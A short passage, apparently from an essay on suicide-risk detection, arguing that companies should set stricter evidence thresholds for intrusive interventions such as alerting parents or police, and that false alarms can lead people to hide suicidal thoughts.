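The harm from a false alarm also depends on the intervention. Telling a parent or calling the police could do far more damage than showing a helpline number, so these two steps need much stronger evidence. A company therefore shouldn't use the same threshold for every intervention.

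False alarms can also lead to missed crises if people learn from them to keep quiet about suicidal thoughts. A company that considers only how much false alarms irritate users will underestimate the harm they do.
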